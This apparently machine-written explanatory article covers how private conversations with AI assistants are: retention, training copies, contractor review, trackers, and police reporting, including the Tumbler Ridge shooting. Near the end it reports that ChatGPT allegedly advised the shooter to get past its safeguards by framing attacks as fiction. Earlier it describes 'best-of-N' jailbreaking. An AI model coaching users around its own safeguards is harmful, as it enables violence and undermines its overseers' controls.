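# How private are conversations with AI assistants and workplace chat tools?

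## What it means for a chat to be private or confidential

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold written conversations with users, while workplace chat tools such as Slack and Microsoft Teams carry messages between colleagues. The company that runs either kind of tool, called the provider, receives every message and usually keeps a copy for some time. People write things in these tools that they would leave out of a letter or a formal email. Whether they can expect privacy depends on who might want to read the messages later and on what "private" means in their case.

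Consider an employee who has had chest pains for a month and missed two deadlines. Her manager has put her on a performance plan. She asks an AI assistant whether stress could cause the pains, whether she has to mention them at work, and whether the plan looks like retaliation for a complaint she made in the spring.

Questions like hers are common. Thirteen per cent of participants in the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) had gone to ChatGPT for legal guidance, and substantial shares had discussed their health or finances with it. People also tend to reveal more in a conversation than in a search box. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the first half of a legal study of consumer chatbots, Christakis (2026) contrasts a search for "symptoms headache nausea" with a chatbot message in which the same person adds how long it has gone on,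 which relative they have not told, and that they cannot afford a specialist yet. The employee's questions, dated and in her own words, link a possible heart condition to missed deadlines and her opinion of her manager.

### Who might read the message

A question typed into an AI assistant goes first to the provider. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes how the provider's software combines the question with the earlier conversation, the provider's own instructions and any "memories" from past chats, then sends everything to a model on the provider's servers. Some services, such as OpenRouter, can pass the question on to another company's model, so two companies may receive it. The model works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for pieces of text. Tokens don't hide the text from the provider, because the encoding is reversible, as *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy,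 and Privilege* (2026), a report by a New York City Bar Association task force of lawyers, notes.

So far only machines have handled the message. Whether a person at the company reads it depends on the provider's rules for human review. In February 2026, Christakis compared the policies and settings of five consumer services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek). All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Google warns users of this in the chat interface itself. Christakis did not audit what the companies do, so his comparison does not show how often reviewers open ordinary chats.

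The employer may be able to read the message if the employee used an account the employer supplied. An opponent in a lawsuit may also get it, including her employer if she sues over the performance plan. Police can demand the conversation from the provider, and a provider that finds a conversation alarming can also report it to the police unasked. Strangers may see it if it leaks. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* Part 2 (Christakis, 2026) lists earlier incidents in which chatbot conversations got out through open databases, chat-sharing features, trackers and exposed login credentials.

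Some users fear another kind of leak, in which the model learns their words during training and repeats them to somebody else. The New York City Bar Association's task force thinks this very unlikely for a message that appears once among trillions of words, and adds that a fragment the model did memorise would carry no label showing who wrote it. The missing label is less reassuring if the fragment itself contains a name, and Christakis still asks providers to publish their safeguards against such repetition and the risk that remains. But the task force is surely right to distinguish the model from the stored log of the chat, because in most of the situations above somebody reads the log.

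### Private against whom

A message is private only with respect to particular people or organizations. *A Framework for Analyzing and Comparing Privacy States* (Rubel and Biava, 2014) treats privacy as a relation between a person, some domain of information about that person, and another party who does or does not have the information. In the paper's example, a man called Zeke may have health information that is private with respect to his coworker but not his insurer, while his reading habits are private with respect to that insurer.

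Philosophers disagree about what it means to have privacy against someone, and this matters for stored chats. On access accounts, a person has privacy against anyone who does not or cannot get at the information. On control accounts, she has privacy if she decides who gets the information. Suppose an employee's chat log sits on a provider's server for a month and nobody opens it. On a control account, she lost some privacy against the provider as soon as she sent her messages, but on an access account that counts only actual reading, she has lost none yet.

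A third view, Rubel's own, is that a person's privacy shrinks when somebody becomes able to draw reasonable conclusions about them, even wrong ones. If a medical record mistakenly says that a patient has Lyme disease, a reader of the record has good grounds for a false belief about the patient's health. On Martijn Blaauw's rival account, privacy is a matter of what others *know*, so the patient loses none in this case. Similarly, if an AI assistant wrongly guesses that an employee has a heart condition, a manager who reads the chat will form a false belief about her health, and she could lose a promotion because of it.

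### Whose account, and who is at the other end

A consumer account, free or paid, is one that a person opens for themselves under the provider's public terms. Christakis's test is whether the provider markets the plan to individuals and applies its standard consumer policies to it. By that test, ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscriptions are consumer accounts, like the free version. A workplace account comes from an employer that has a business contract with the provider. An administrator at the employer controls the account's settings, its exports and how long it keeps messages.

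Consumer and business accounts protect users' chats from different people. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train models on business customers' conversations by default, but consumers have to opt out, according to the policies that the New York City Bar Association's task force reviewed. Some business customers can also arrange zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers after replying. An ordinary business contract keeps chats out of training but still lets the provider store them for a while.

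The employer is the customer for a workplace account, and the account gives the employee less privacy from the employer than a personal one does. Microsoft's compliance software audits every interaction with the Copilot assistant and copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them, according to company documentation cited in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026). Illingworth also writes that nobody has yet shown an employer reading such a chat and disciplining the employee for its contents. An employee who moves her questions from the company's assistant to a personal account on her own phone gains much more privacy from her employer but loses some from the provider.

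In Slack or Teams the other party is a person. A colleague who receives a message about the manager can remember it, repeat it at lunch, take a screenshot or testify about it, and the employer and the provider have their copies as well. An assistant does not gossip. On the other hand, a friend can keep a confidence and a doctor has to, and the software at the other end of an AI chat can owe the employee nothing. Whatever duty exists belongs to the company that runs it. (If she pastes the assistant's answer into a Teams message, she has both problems.)

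### Four things "private" can mean

In the plainest sense, a chat is private if nobody but the user can read it. Chats with ordinary online assistants are not private in this sense, because the provider must process the text to answer it. Encrypting messages on their way to the server protects them from eavesdroppers on the network but not from the provider. A temporary chat is left out of the user's history, which hides it from someone who picks up the user's phone, but the provider may still keep a copy for a limited time. Running a downloadable model on one's own computer comes much closer to this kind of privacy, though the assistant is usually weaker. A few services now use confidential computing, which processes chats in hardware designed to stop the server's operator from reading them.

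Most users of online assistants have a promise of confidentiality, meaning that the provider can read the chat but undertakes to limit who does and for what purpose. Some of these undertakings appear in terms of service, which are a contract that the user accepts. Others appear in a privacy policy, which the New York City Bar Association's task force stresses is generally a one-sided notice written to satisfy privacy statutes. The task force warns courts against treating such a policy as proof that users consented to everything it mentions. That helps users, but it also suggests that they have bargained for less than they may suppose. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King et al., 2025) examines 28 documents from six chatbot developers and concludes that all six use people's chats to train their systems, though the documents often describe this with hedged wording such as "may".

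The law requires doctors to keep what patients tell them confidential, regardless of the small print. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, points out that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical information, does not cover conversations with chatbots. The employee's description of her chest pains is therefore a medical confidence when she gives it to a clinic's nurse, but an ordinary business record when she gives it to a consumer assistant.

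A provider's promise also cannot override its legal duties. The retention period is how long a provider or employer keeps a message before deleting it. A legal hold is a duty to keep records that would otherwise be deleted, because a current or expected lawsuit or investigation needs them. A glossary from George Washington University's law school describes it as suspending the records' "normal disposition". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena them from outsiders such as the provider. The law firm Williams Mullen considers AI chat logs discoverable when they are relevant to the case, proportionate to its needs and not privileged (*AI Tools, Legal Advice and the Limits of Attorney-Client Privilege*, 2026).

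The third sense, a reasonable expectation of privacy, is a legal test that in its constitutional form restrains the American government rather than companies. It comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), a wiretapping case. As EBSCO's reference entry summarises Justice John Marshall Harlan's test, a person's conduct must show an expectation of privacy, and society must be willing to call that expectation reasonable, so a user's sincere belief is not enough. Under the third-party doctrine, a person can lose this protection for information she voluntarily hands to someone else, such as bank records. Every message to an assistant goes to someone else, so the reach of the doctrine matters a great deal, and courts have been narrowing it for some digital records. Similar wording appears in disputes between employees and employers, with different consequences. In the European Union, the General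 Data Protection Regulation binds providers and employers directly and limits why they may use personal data and how much they may collect.

Privilege is the narrowest of the four and, where it applies, the strongest. It is a right to refuse to hand over something that exists and that the other side wants. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. The legal publisher PLI lists five elements, including the presence of an attorney, and the employee's evening conversation did not involve one. Work product is material that someone prepares for a lawsuit, which the other side usually cannot obtain. People other than the lawyer can create it, according to Perkins Coie's *Internal Investigations* (2022), so it covers more than the privilege does. It is also harder to lose. Telling an outsider can destroy attorney-client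 privilege, while work product protection generally survives unless the material reaches the opponent or becomes likely to. American judges have already disagreed about whether notes that someone makes with an AI assistant qualify.

### One message, several answers

A chat may be protected from police searches without a warrant and still not be confidential in law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, tells chatbot users that they have "a reasonable expectation of privacy" in what they type. It is writing about the police, who in its view must get a warrant. Christakis, in his second part, writes that people confide in chatbots as though the conversation were private, and that "in law, it is not". He is comparing the chat with the same words spoken in a consulting room or a lawyer's office, where a duty of confidence would apply.

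EFF is an advocacy group, and its constitutional claim goes further than the courts have gone on AI chats, though it has some support from a statute. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on access to messages that online services hold, requires police to get a warrant for both prompts and replies, even though the user is writing to a computer rather than a person. OpenAI's published policy is to give law enforcement the content of chats only on a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes Grok, has a looser policy that also mentions subpoenas.

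None of this prevents an opponent in a civil lawsuit from obtaining a chat. If the employee used her personal account, a detective may need a judge to find probable cause before reading about her chest pains. But once she sues her employer, its lawyers can request the chat as a document relevant to her claim. The employer may therefore read the conversation a year later, even though it had no access to her account when she wrote it. Deleting the chat after she has decided to sue would be risky, because by then she may have a legal duty to keep it.

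## What AI providers store, and for how long

An AI provider can keep several records of one question to an assistant: the conversation in the user's history, details the assistant remembers for later chats, a score from safety software, and a version for training new models. The provider keeps these records for different lengths of time, and deleting the chat removes only some of them. If an employer's lawyers ask for a year-old chat, what they can obtain depends on which records still exist.

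### From the prompt to the history

When an employee asks an AI assistant about chest pains, the provider receives more than her question. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers prompts, uploaded files (such as a performance plan), the assistant's answers and the intermediate steps of its reasoning, along with device, browser and location details. Before storing the location with the chat, Google rounds it to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users in it.

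The provider stores each conversation on its servers and shows it in the user's history. OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it or, in a workplace account, until the employer's retention setting removes it, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat does not change this. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Microsoft also keeps conversations in its consumer Copilot for 18 months by default.

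When a user deletes a chat in ChatGPT or Claude, it disappears from their view immediately, and the provider erases it from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI can keep a chat longer for security reasons or because the law requires it. For example, a court order in the New York Times's lawsuit made OpenAI keep even deleted consumer chats until 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The 30-day limit also does not apply to chats that OpenAI has already stripped of names and other identifying details and detached from the account.

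Under Anthropic's current rules for personal Claude accounts, *How long do you store my data?*, the 30-day retention period starts when the user deletes a chat, not when the user writes it. A chat that nobody deletes can stay in the history much longer.

The other three companies are vaguer about what happens on their servers after a user deletes something. Microsoft says Copilot users can delete conversations at any time but gives no deadline for erasing the server copy. Google refers Gemini users to its general retention policy on that point. Meta explains how to delete every chat with Meta AI and says the user will "no longer see" them in the app, but does not mention its servers. Its privacy policy gives no fixed period either. According to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, Meta decides how long it needs information "on a case-by-case basis".

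Attachments and recordings can follow different rules from the text of a chat. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately, in areas of the app called Library and Space, and deleting the chat does not delete that file. The employee could therefore delete her chats about her performance plan and still have the plan in her account. Copilot's camera feature discards images when the session ends but may save a transcript. Meta AI keeps the recording of a spoken conversation in the history only temporarily, but the written transcript remains.

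### Temporary chats

ChatGPT leaves temporary chats out of the user's history, but OpenAI can store them for up to 30 days after they are written for safety reasons, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Deleted chats can last 30 days after deletion, and saved chats remain until the user deletes them. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat, and the user's usual memory and training settings apply to it.

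While a chat stays temporary, ChatGPT makes no new memories from it and OpenAI does not train on it. Before the first message, the user chooses whether to personalise the chat, which lets ChatGPT draw on existing memories. Even with personalisation off, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Some custom versions of ChatGPT also send data to other companies, which can keep it for longer than 30 days under their own policies.

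Google's period is much shorter, at 72 hours, for temporary Gemini chats and for all chats by users who have switched off a setting called Keep Activity. Google keeps these chats that long to answer the user, recover from system failures and protect its services. But if a user with Keep Activity off reports a bad answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats along with the report. It keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years.

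Anthropic excludes Claude's incognito chats from training, including for users who have allowed training on the rest of their conversations.

### Memory

Memory features carry details from one conversation into later ones, which can create a second record of something the user has said. If the employee asks Gemini for a recipe in April while a colleague is looking at her screen, it might suggest one suited to someone with a heart problem.

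Google warns that Gemini's memory may use sensitive information from past chats. Users can stop Gemini from drawing on a chat by deleting it, but saved instructions remain until they delete those too. Microsoft is more cautious with Copilot, which it designed to leave health, ethnicity and political views out of personalisation, except in a separate health feature that users opt into. Microsoft also advises people not to share sensitive information that they would not want it to use, so it does not seem to regard the filter as a complete safeguard.

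Memory and chat history often have separate controls. Switching off personalisation deletes Copilot's memories but leaves all past conversations in the history. ChatGPT lists its memory controls under a different heading from its other data settings, and Meta has a separate help page on deleting details from Meta AI's memory. A user who wants to remove a subject completely would need to check both memory and history.

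### Copies for training

AI providers may keep consumer chats for years if they use them for training. In 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that users could choose whether to allow training on their chats. If they agreed, the company would keep those chats for five years. The existing 30-day retention period would continue for everyone else. After 8 October 2025, existing users had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude.

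The five-year rule covers only chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training, so adding a question to an old chat brings that chat under the rule. Anthropic keeps the long-lived copies in de-identified form and promises not to use deleted chats for future training. But the 30-day limit on its help page applies to ordinary storage, and the page gives no earlier end date for de-identified copies already in the training system, so those copies may last the full five years.

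Removing names protects privacy less in chats than in most records. Microsoft strips names, phone numbers, addresses and similar identifiers from Copilot conversations before training on them. But if an employee's chat describes a month of chest pains, two missed deadlines and a complaint made in the spring, her manager could still easily recognise her.

Claude and ChatGPT let users opt out of training without losing their chat history. Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both training and history, so a user who doesn't want Google to train on her future chats has to give up her saved history and some connected apps. Microsoft's opt-out applies only to future conversations. Meta tells users that it uses their conversations to improve its AI, and that it may share messages with selected partners when its assistant can't answer them.

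Deleting a chat has no effect on a model that has already learned from it. Anthropic says the data stay in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

Pressing the thumbs-down button under a Claude answer also sends Anthropic data about the exchange, which the company keeps for five years.

### Safety flags

Providers run safety classifiers, which are programs that score conversations for signs of prohibited use. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a Claude chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. During the last five of those years, Anthropic could still have a record that its software judged the chat a violation but no longer have the chat itself, so nobody could check whether the software was right.

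OpenAI does not specify how long it may keep data under its security exception. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have read them, even when the user deletes them. It disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Google may keep some other data longer to prevent fraud and abuse.

### A chat from 1 March 2026

Suppose the employee writes to an assistant from a personal account on Sunday 1 March 2026 and deletes the conversation on Tuesday 10 March. The table below gives the latest date each copy could still exist. It assumes that any flag is raised the day she writes, that no lawsuit or investigation forces the provider to keep more, and that periods of a year or longer run from March 2026. The providers mostly do not say exactly when those longer periods start, so the dates could be slightly off.

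| Service and setting | No safety flag | Flagged on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chat | 9 April 2026 | No fixed date |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat, never saved | 31 March 2026 | No separate date given |
| Claude, training off | 9 April 2026 | Text: March 2028. Scores: March 2033 |
| Claude, training on | Chat: 9 April 2026. De-identified copy: March 2031 | Text: March 2028. De-identified copy: March 2031. Scores: March 2033 |
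| Gemini, Keep Activity on | Account copy: no date in the Gemini notice. Copy read by reviewers: March 2029 | Copy read by reviewers: March 2029, or later for security reasons |
| Gemini, temporary chat | 4 March 2026 | Copy read by reviewers: March 2029, or later for security reasons |
| Copilot | No deadline given | No deadline given |
| Meta AI | No deadline given | No deadline given |

The table leaves out some copies. If the user had given Claude's answer a thumbs-down, Anthropic would keep data until March 2031. There is no end date for a ChatGPT copy that OpenAI had de-identified before 10 March, or for a model already trained on the chat. The table applies the rules the companies published later in 2026, and these change often. Google last revised its Gemini notice on 29 June, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes changes to its consumer policy that took effect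 on 8 July.

If the employer's lawyers subpoena OpenAI or Anthropic in March 2027, the ordinary account copy of the employee's deleted chat should be long gone, unless someone has flagged the chat or ordered its preservation. If she had not deleted it, it would still be in her ChatGPT history, and Gemini and Copilot would keep it until 1 September 2027 under their default settings. Deleting a chat therefore protects most people much more than the exceptions might suggest, as long as they have no legal duty to keep it.

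### What European law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union legal rights over these copies. It requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it for a stated purpose, but it sets no number of days. ConductAtlas contrasts Meta's case-by-case approach with this rule. The two may be compatible, because a company's needs vary from case to case, but users have little way of telling whether Meta has judged their own case correctly.

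The right of access lets users request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. This is one of the few ways to learn about records that the app never shows. OpenAI takes privacy requests through an online portal or by email.

She can also ask for erasure, which can cover records that the delete button leaves behind, outside the visible history. A company can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. Erasure is harder to get for de-identified copies. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but it still covers data that someone could trace to a person. If Google has detached a reviewed chat from the employee's account and can show that it is unable to find which one was hers, it may not have to act on her request unless she helps identify the chat, perhaps by quoting a distinctive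 sentence.

Some rights depend on a company's legal ground for using data. Google relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature, and European users can withdraw it at any time. To improve its models, Google relies on its "legitimate interests", so users can object but Google does not have to ask them first. They can also ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. OpenAI lets people request the removal of verifiable personal information from its models' output. That may stop ChatGPT from repeating a fact about someone, but it is not the same as erasing the fact from the model.

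### Zero data retention

Zero data retention, under which the provider keeps neither prompt nor answer, would avoid most of these copies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it as a promise to eligible customers of its API, the service through which businesses connect their own software to a model. The 2025 court order did not cover data that OpenAI never logged. Without such an agreement, Anthropic generally deletes API data within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention to consumers on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

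On 9 June 2026 Anthropic removed this option for businesses using its best models, which it calls Mythos-class, and began requiring that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days. These models are Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable, a public version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. The rule applies on every platform, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's Bedrock service blocks requests to Fable 5 unless the customer has switched on data sharing with Anthropic. Nothing changed for personal Claude accounts, because Anthropic was already storing their chats.

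Anthropic argues that its software must compare requests over a period to catch some attacks, which it cannot do if it discards each request immediately. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many sessions that look harmless individually. By default, no employee can read the stored text. If software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

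The rule was unpopular, as Anthropic had expected. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the change would "pose real risks to our business success". A day after the rule took effect, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because strict rules govern who may see some of their material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Storing such data with Anthropic would also have meant notifying clients and changing contracts.

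The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data for as long as a legitimate purpose requires, and keeping them for 30 days to detect attacks could well qualify. Willing (2026) therefore overstates the case in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* by writing that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements. The customers' duties to their own clients seem a better explanation of why they could not accept the retention requirement.

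In August, OpenAI announced a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across related requests while the data stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) described a similar design. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them, and alerts go to the customer's security team. A public beta opened in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses.

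These designs support Anthropic's claim that someone has to keep a record for a while, but they also show that the customer can keep it instead of Anthropic. The trade-off is that the customer's own staff investigate the alerts, which works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password and less well when the people who run the account are misusing it. "Zero retention" is a slightly odd name because the customer still has a full log, and an opponent in a lawsuit could ask the customer for it.

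Anthropic still requires data to be retained for at least 30 days by default, despite Willing's headline that it dropped the requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, whose list included Claude Fable 5.2 as of November 2026, sets this minimum. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications until they move to the new system, and Anthropic can withdraw this exception.

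The dispute may make little difference to an employee who types into a chat window at work. It concerned businesses that reach Claude through the API or cloud platforms, or that use its coding tool under a zero-retention agreement. Claude's ordinary chat for business customers already had standard retention before June, so if her employer supplies that version, her questions are stored whichever model answers them.

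## How conversations leave the provider without a legal order

Most stored chats go unread until the provider deletes them. Before then, though, the provider may share or expose some of them without a subpoena or warrant. It may show them to contractors, pass details to an advertising company, report a user to the police or expose chats by mistake. The employee who asked about her chest pains is unlikely to be reported to the police, since she threatened nobody, but contractors or advertisers could still learn about her symptoms, or a leak could reveal them.

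### Human review

Providers have people read chats for safety and to improve their models. Safety review begins with classifiers that score conversations for prohibited use. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI explained that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team trained in its usage policies, which can ban the account. Christakis found that the criteria, number of cases and error rates for this process are almost entirely hidden from the public.

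People can read a chat for quality review even if nothing in it raised concern. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drew on leaked documents and real prompts to report that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones. The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to train it, among other things, to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as a person. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

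The contractors don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and roughly where they live. So a reviewer rating the employee's request for a recipe might also learn about her chest pains.

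OpenAI tries to remove personal information with a model called Privacy Filter before contractors review conversations for quality. OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and redact too little when it has little context. Even a perfect filter would leave the story, which people who know the writer could recognise. Few contractors will know the writer, though, so for most people the harm of quality review is that a stranger reads something they thought nobody would read.

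If 500 contractors each read 40 chats a day for 250 days a year, they would read five million chats a year, or about one for every 180 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The staffing figures are only illustrative, but the calculation suggests that reviewers could read millions of chats while most users never had one read.

When 404 Media, Cox's publication, asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer. After the story came out, it pointed to a help page. According to OpenAI's help pages on consumer data, staff and outside contractors may look at chats for several reasons, including to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Opting out of training should therefore keep a chat away from the contractors who rate replies, but not from the safety team. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. It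 told 404 Media that this covers users who have opted in, and that it removes account identifiers first.

Later in September, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit in which a few people ask to represent everyone in the same position. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. OpenAI has already acknowledged that contractors read chats and that sensitive details can get past its filter. The outcome will probably depend on whether a help page and an opt-out setting amount to consent.

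In Europe, the question is whether OpenAI told users about its contractors in time. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. An EU banking agency had passed people's comments to an outside consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that the agency's duty to inform people applied when it collected the comments, whether or not the consultancy could identify anyone. On that reasoning, hiding usernames from contractors does not excuse OpenAI from telling European users about the contractors. OpenAI may still have met the duty, because the GDPR lets a company name categories of recipients, such as "service providers", instead of each one. Users may not realise that this phrase can include people who read their conversations.

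### Trackers and advertising

In May 2026 Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, sued OpenAI over two trackers on the ChatGPT website, the Meta Pixel and Google's analytics software. She alleges that they sent conversation topics, email addresses and persistent identifiers to Meta and Google in real time, as PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* reports. Website owners install such trackers, which make each visitor's browser send data to Meta or Google, to measure their traffic and advertising.

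If the allegation is true, the disclosure would matter even if nobody at Meta read a conversation. A topic and an email address are enough to record that a particular person asked about chest pains. An identifier that stays the same from visit to visit could link that question to whatever else Meta knows about the person.

Couture had used ChatGPT for questions about her health and finances. She wants to represent everyone in the United States who has entered queries on the site, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). She is suing under federal and California wiretap laws and for "intrusion upon seclusion", which MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* describes as a California claim for highly offensive privacy violations.

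OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Its main argument is that Couture consented when she created an account and typed her prompts, because she had accepted its privacy policy, as Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user’s privacy suit* (2026) reported in July. In August, OpenAI told Judge Marilyn Huff that its terms and policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

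This argument has two weaknesses. First, users may never have properly seen the terms. In a separate privacy case in August, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of xAI's terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that xAI therefore could not enforce a clause sending disputes to Texas. OpenAI's screens are different and may pass the same test. Second, a warning about "third parties" is very general. A user could accept that OpenAI rents servers from another company without agreeing that Meta should learn what she asks about.

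Federal wiretap law usually permits an interception if one party to the conversation consents, and OpenAI can argue that it was a party. California law generally requires everyone's consent. The federal claim could therefore fail even if Couture never consented, while the California claims survive.

Courts may take time to settle these questions. According to Futurism's *Privacy Who?*, another user brought a similar complaint against the AI search company Perplexity earlier in 2026 and then dropped it.

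A provider that shows advertisements inside its assistant can choose them itself, without sending the conversation to anyone else. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced a test of advertisements on its Free and Go plans. It promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data. It also promised not to show advertisements near sensitive topics such as health or politics, and to let users turn off personalisation.

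Meta goes further and has used people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements and other content across its apps since 16 December 2025, at first leaving out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users elsewhere can't opt out except by not talking to the assistant. Meta promised to exclude some subjects, including health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Under those rules, the employee's chest pains should not bring her advertisements for heart clinics, but advertisements for employment lawyers would be allowed because a dispute with a manager is not on the list. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertisements.

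Under any of these rules, the provider's software has to work out what a chat is about before matching an advertisement to it. The advertiser does not receive the chat, but it may learn something when a user clicks. For example, a law firm that pays to reach people worried about losing their jobs can guess why a visitor has arrived.

### Reports to the police

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services open to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' messages. But a provider may give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. Disclosure under this exception is voluntary, no judge has to approve it, and the Act does not require the provider to tell the user.

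The Act may not cover chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues that it does, but in December 2026 a federal judge in California, while ordering the release of a mass shooter's ChatGPT logs, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, the Act would not restrict an American provider's disclosures, so the provider would not need the emergency exception. Users' privacy would then depend mainly on the provider's own policy and any applicable state or foreign law.

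Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI might refer a case to the police if its human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for users under 18 who are thinking of suicide. The company would try to reach their parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent.

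#### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Its internal systems had flagged the account for signs of possible real-world violence, according to Russell's *Your AI conversations aren't private, and here is the proof*. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided that the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk, a decision that put the standard in dispute.

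The teenager opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Later that month OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral. It said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In the spring Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Survivors, witnesses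 and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence.

Nobody can know whether a call to police in June would have prevented the shooting. Officers might have visited and found nothing they could act on, but they would have had eight months to investigate. OpenAI's reviewers had already read the chats, so reporting them would have meant little further loss of privacy inside the company.

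#### Should providers report more?

Supporters of reporting can point to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. If a therapist may have to break a professional confidence to save a life, it is hard to see why a software company, which has no such duty of confidentiality, should always stay silent. Banning the user without reporting them also does little, since they can open another account, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

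Unlike a therapist, who has met the patient, a safety reviewer has only a transcript, and people type violent things for many reasons, such as writing thrillers, testing the software, describing dreams or venting about an ex-husband. Reviewers cannot ignore everything labelled as fiction, though. According to a Mother Jones investigation that CP24 cites, ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. As a result, novelists will look suspicious too.

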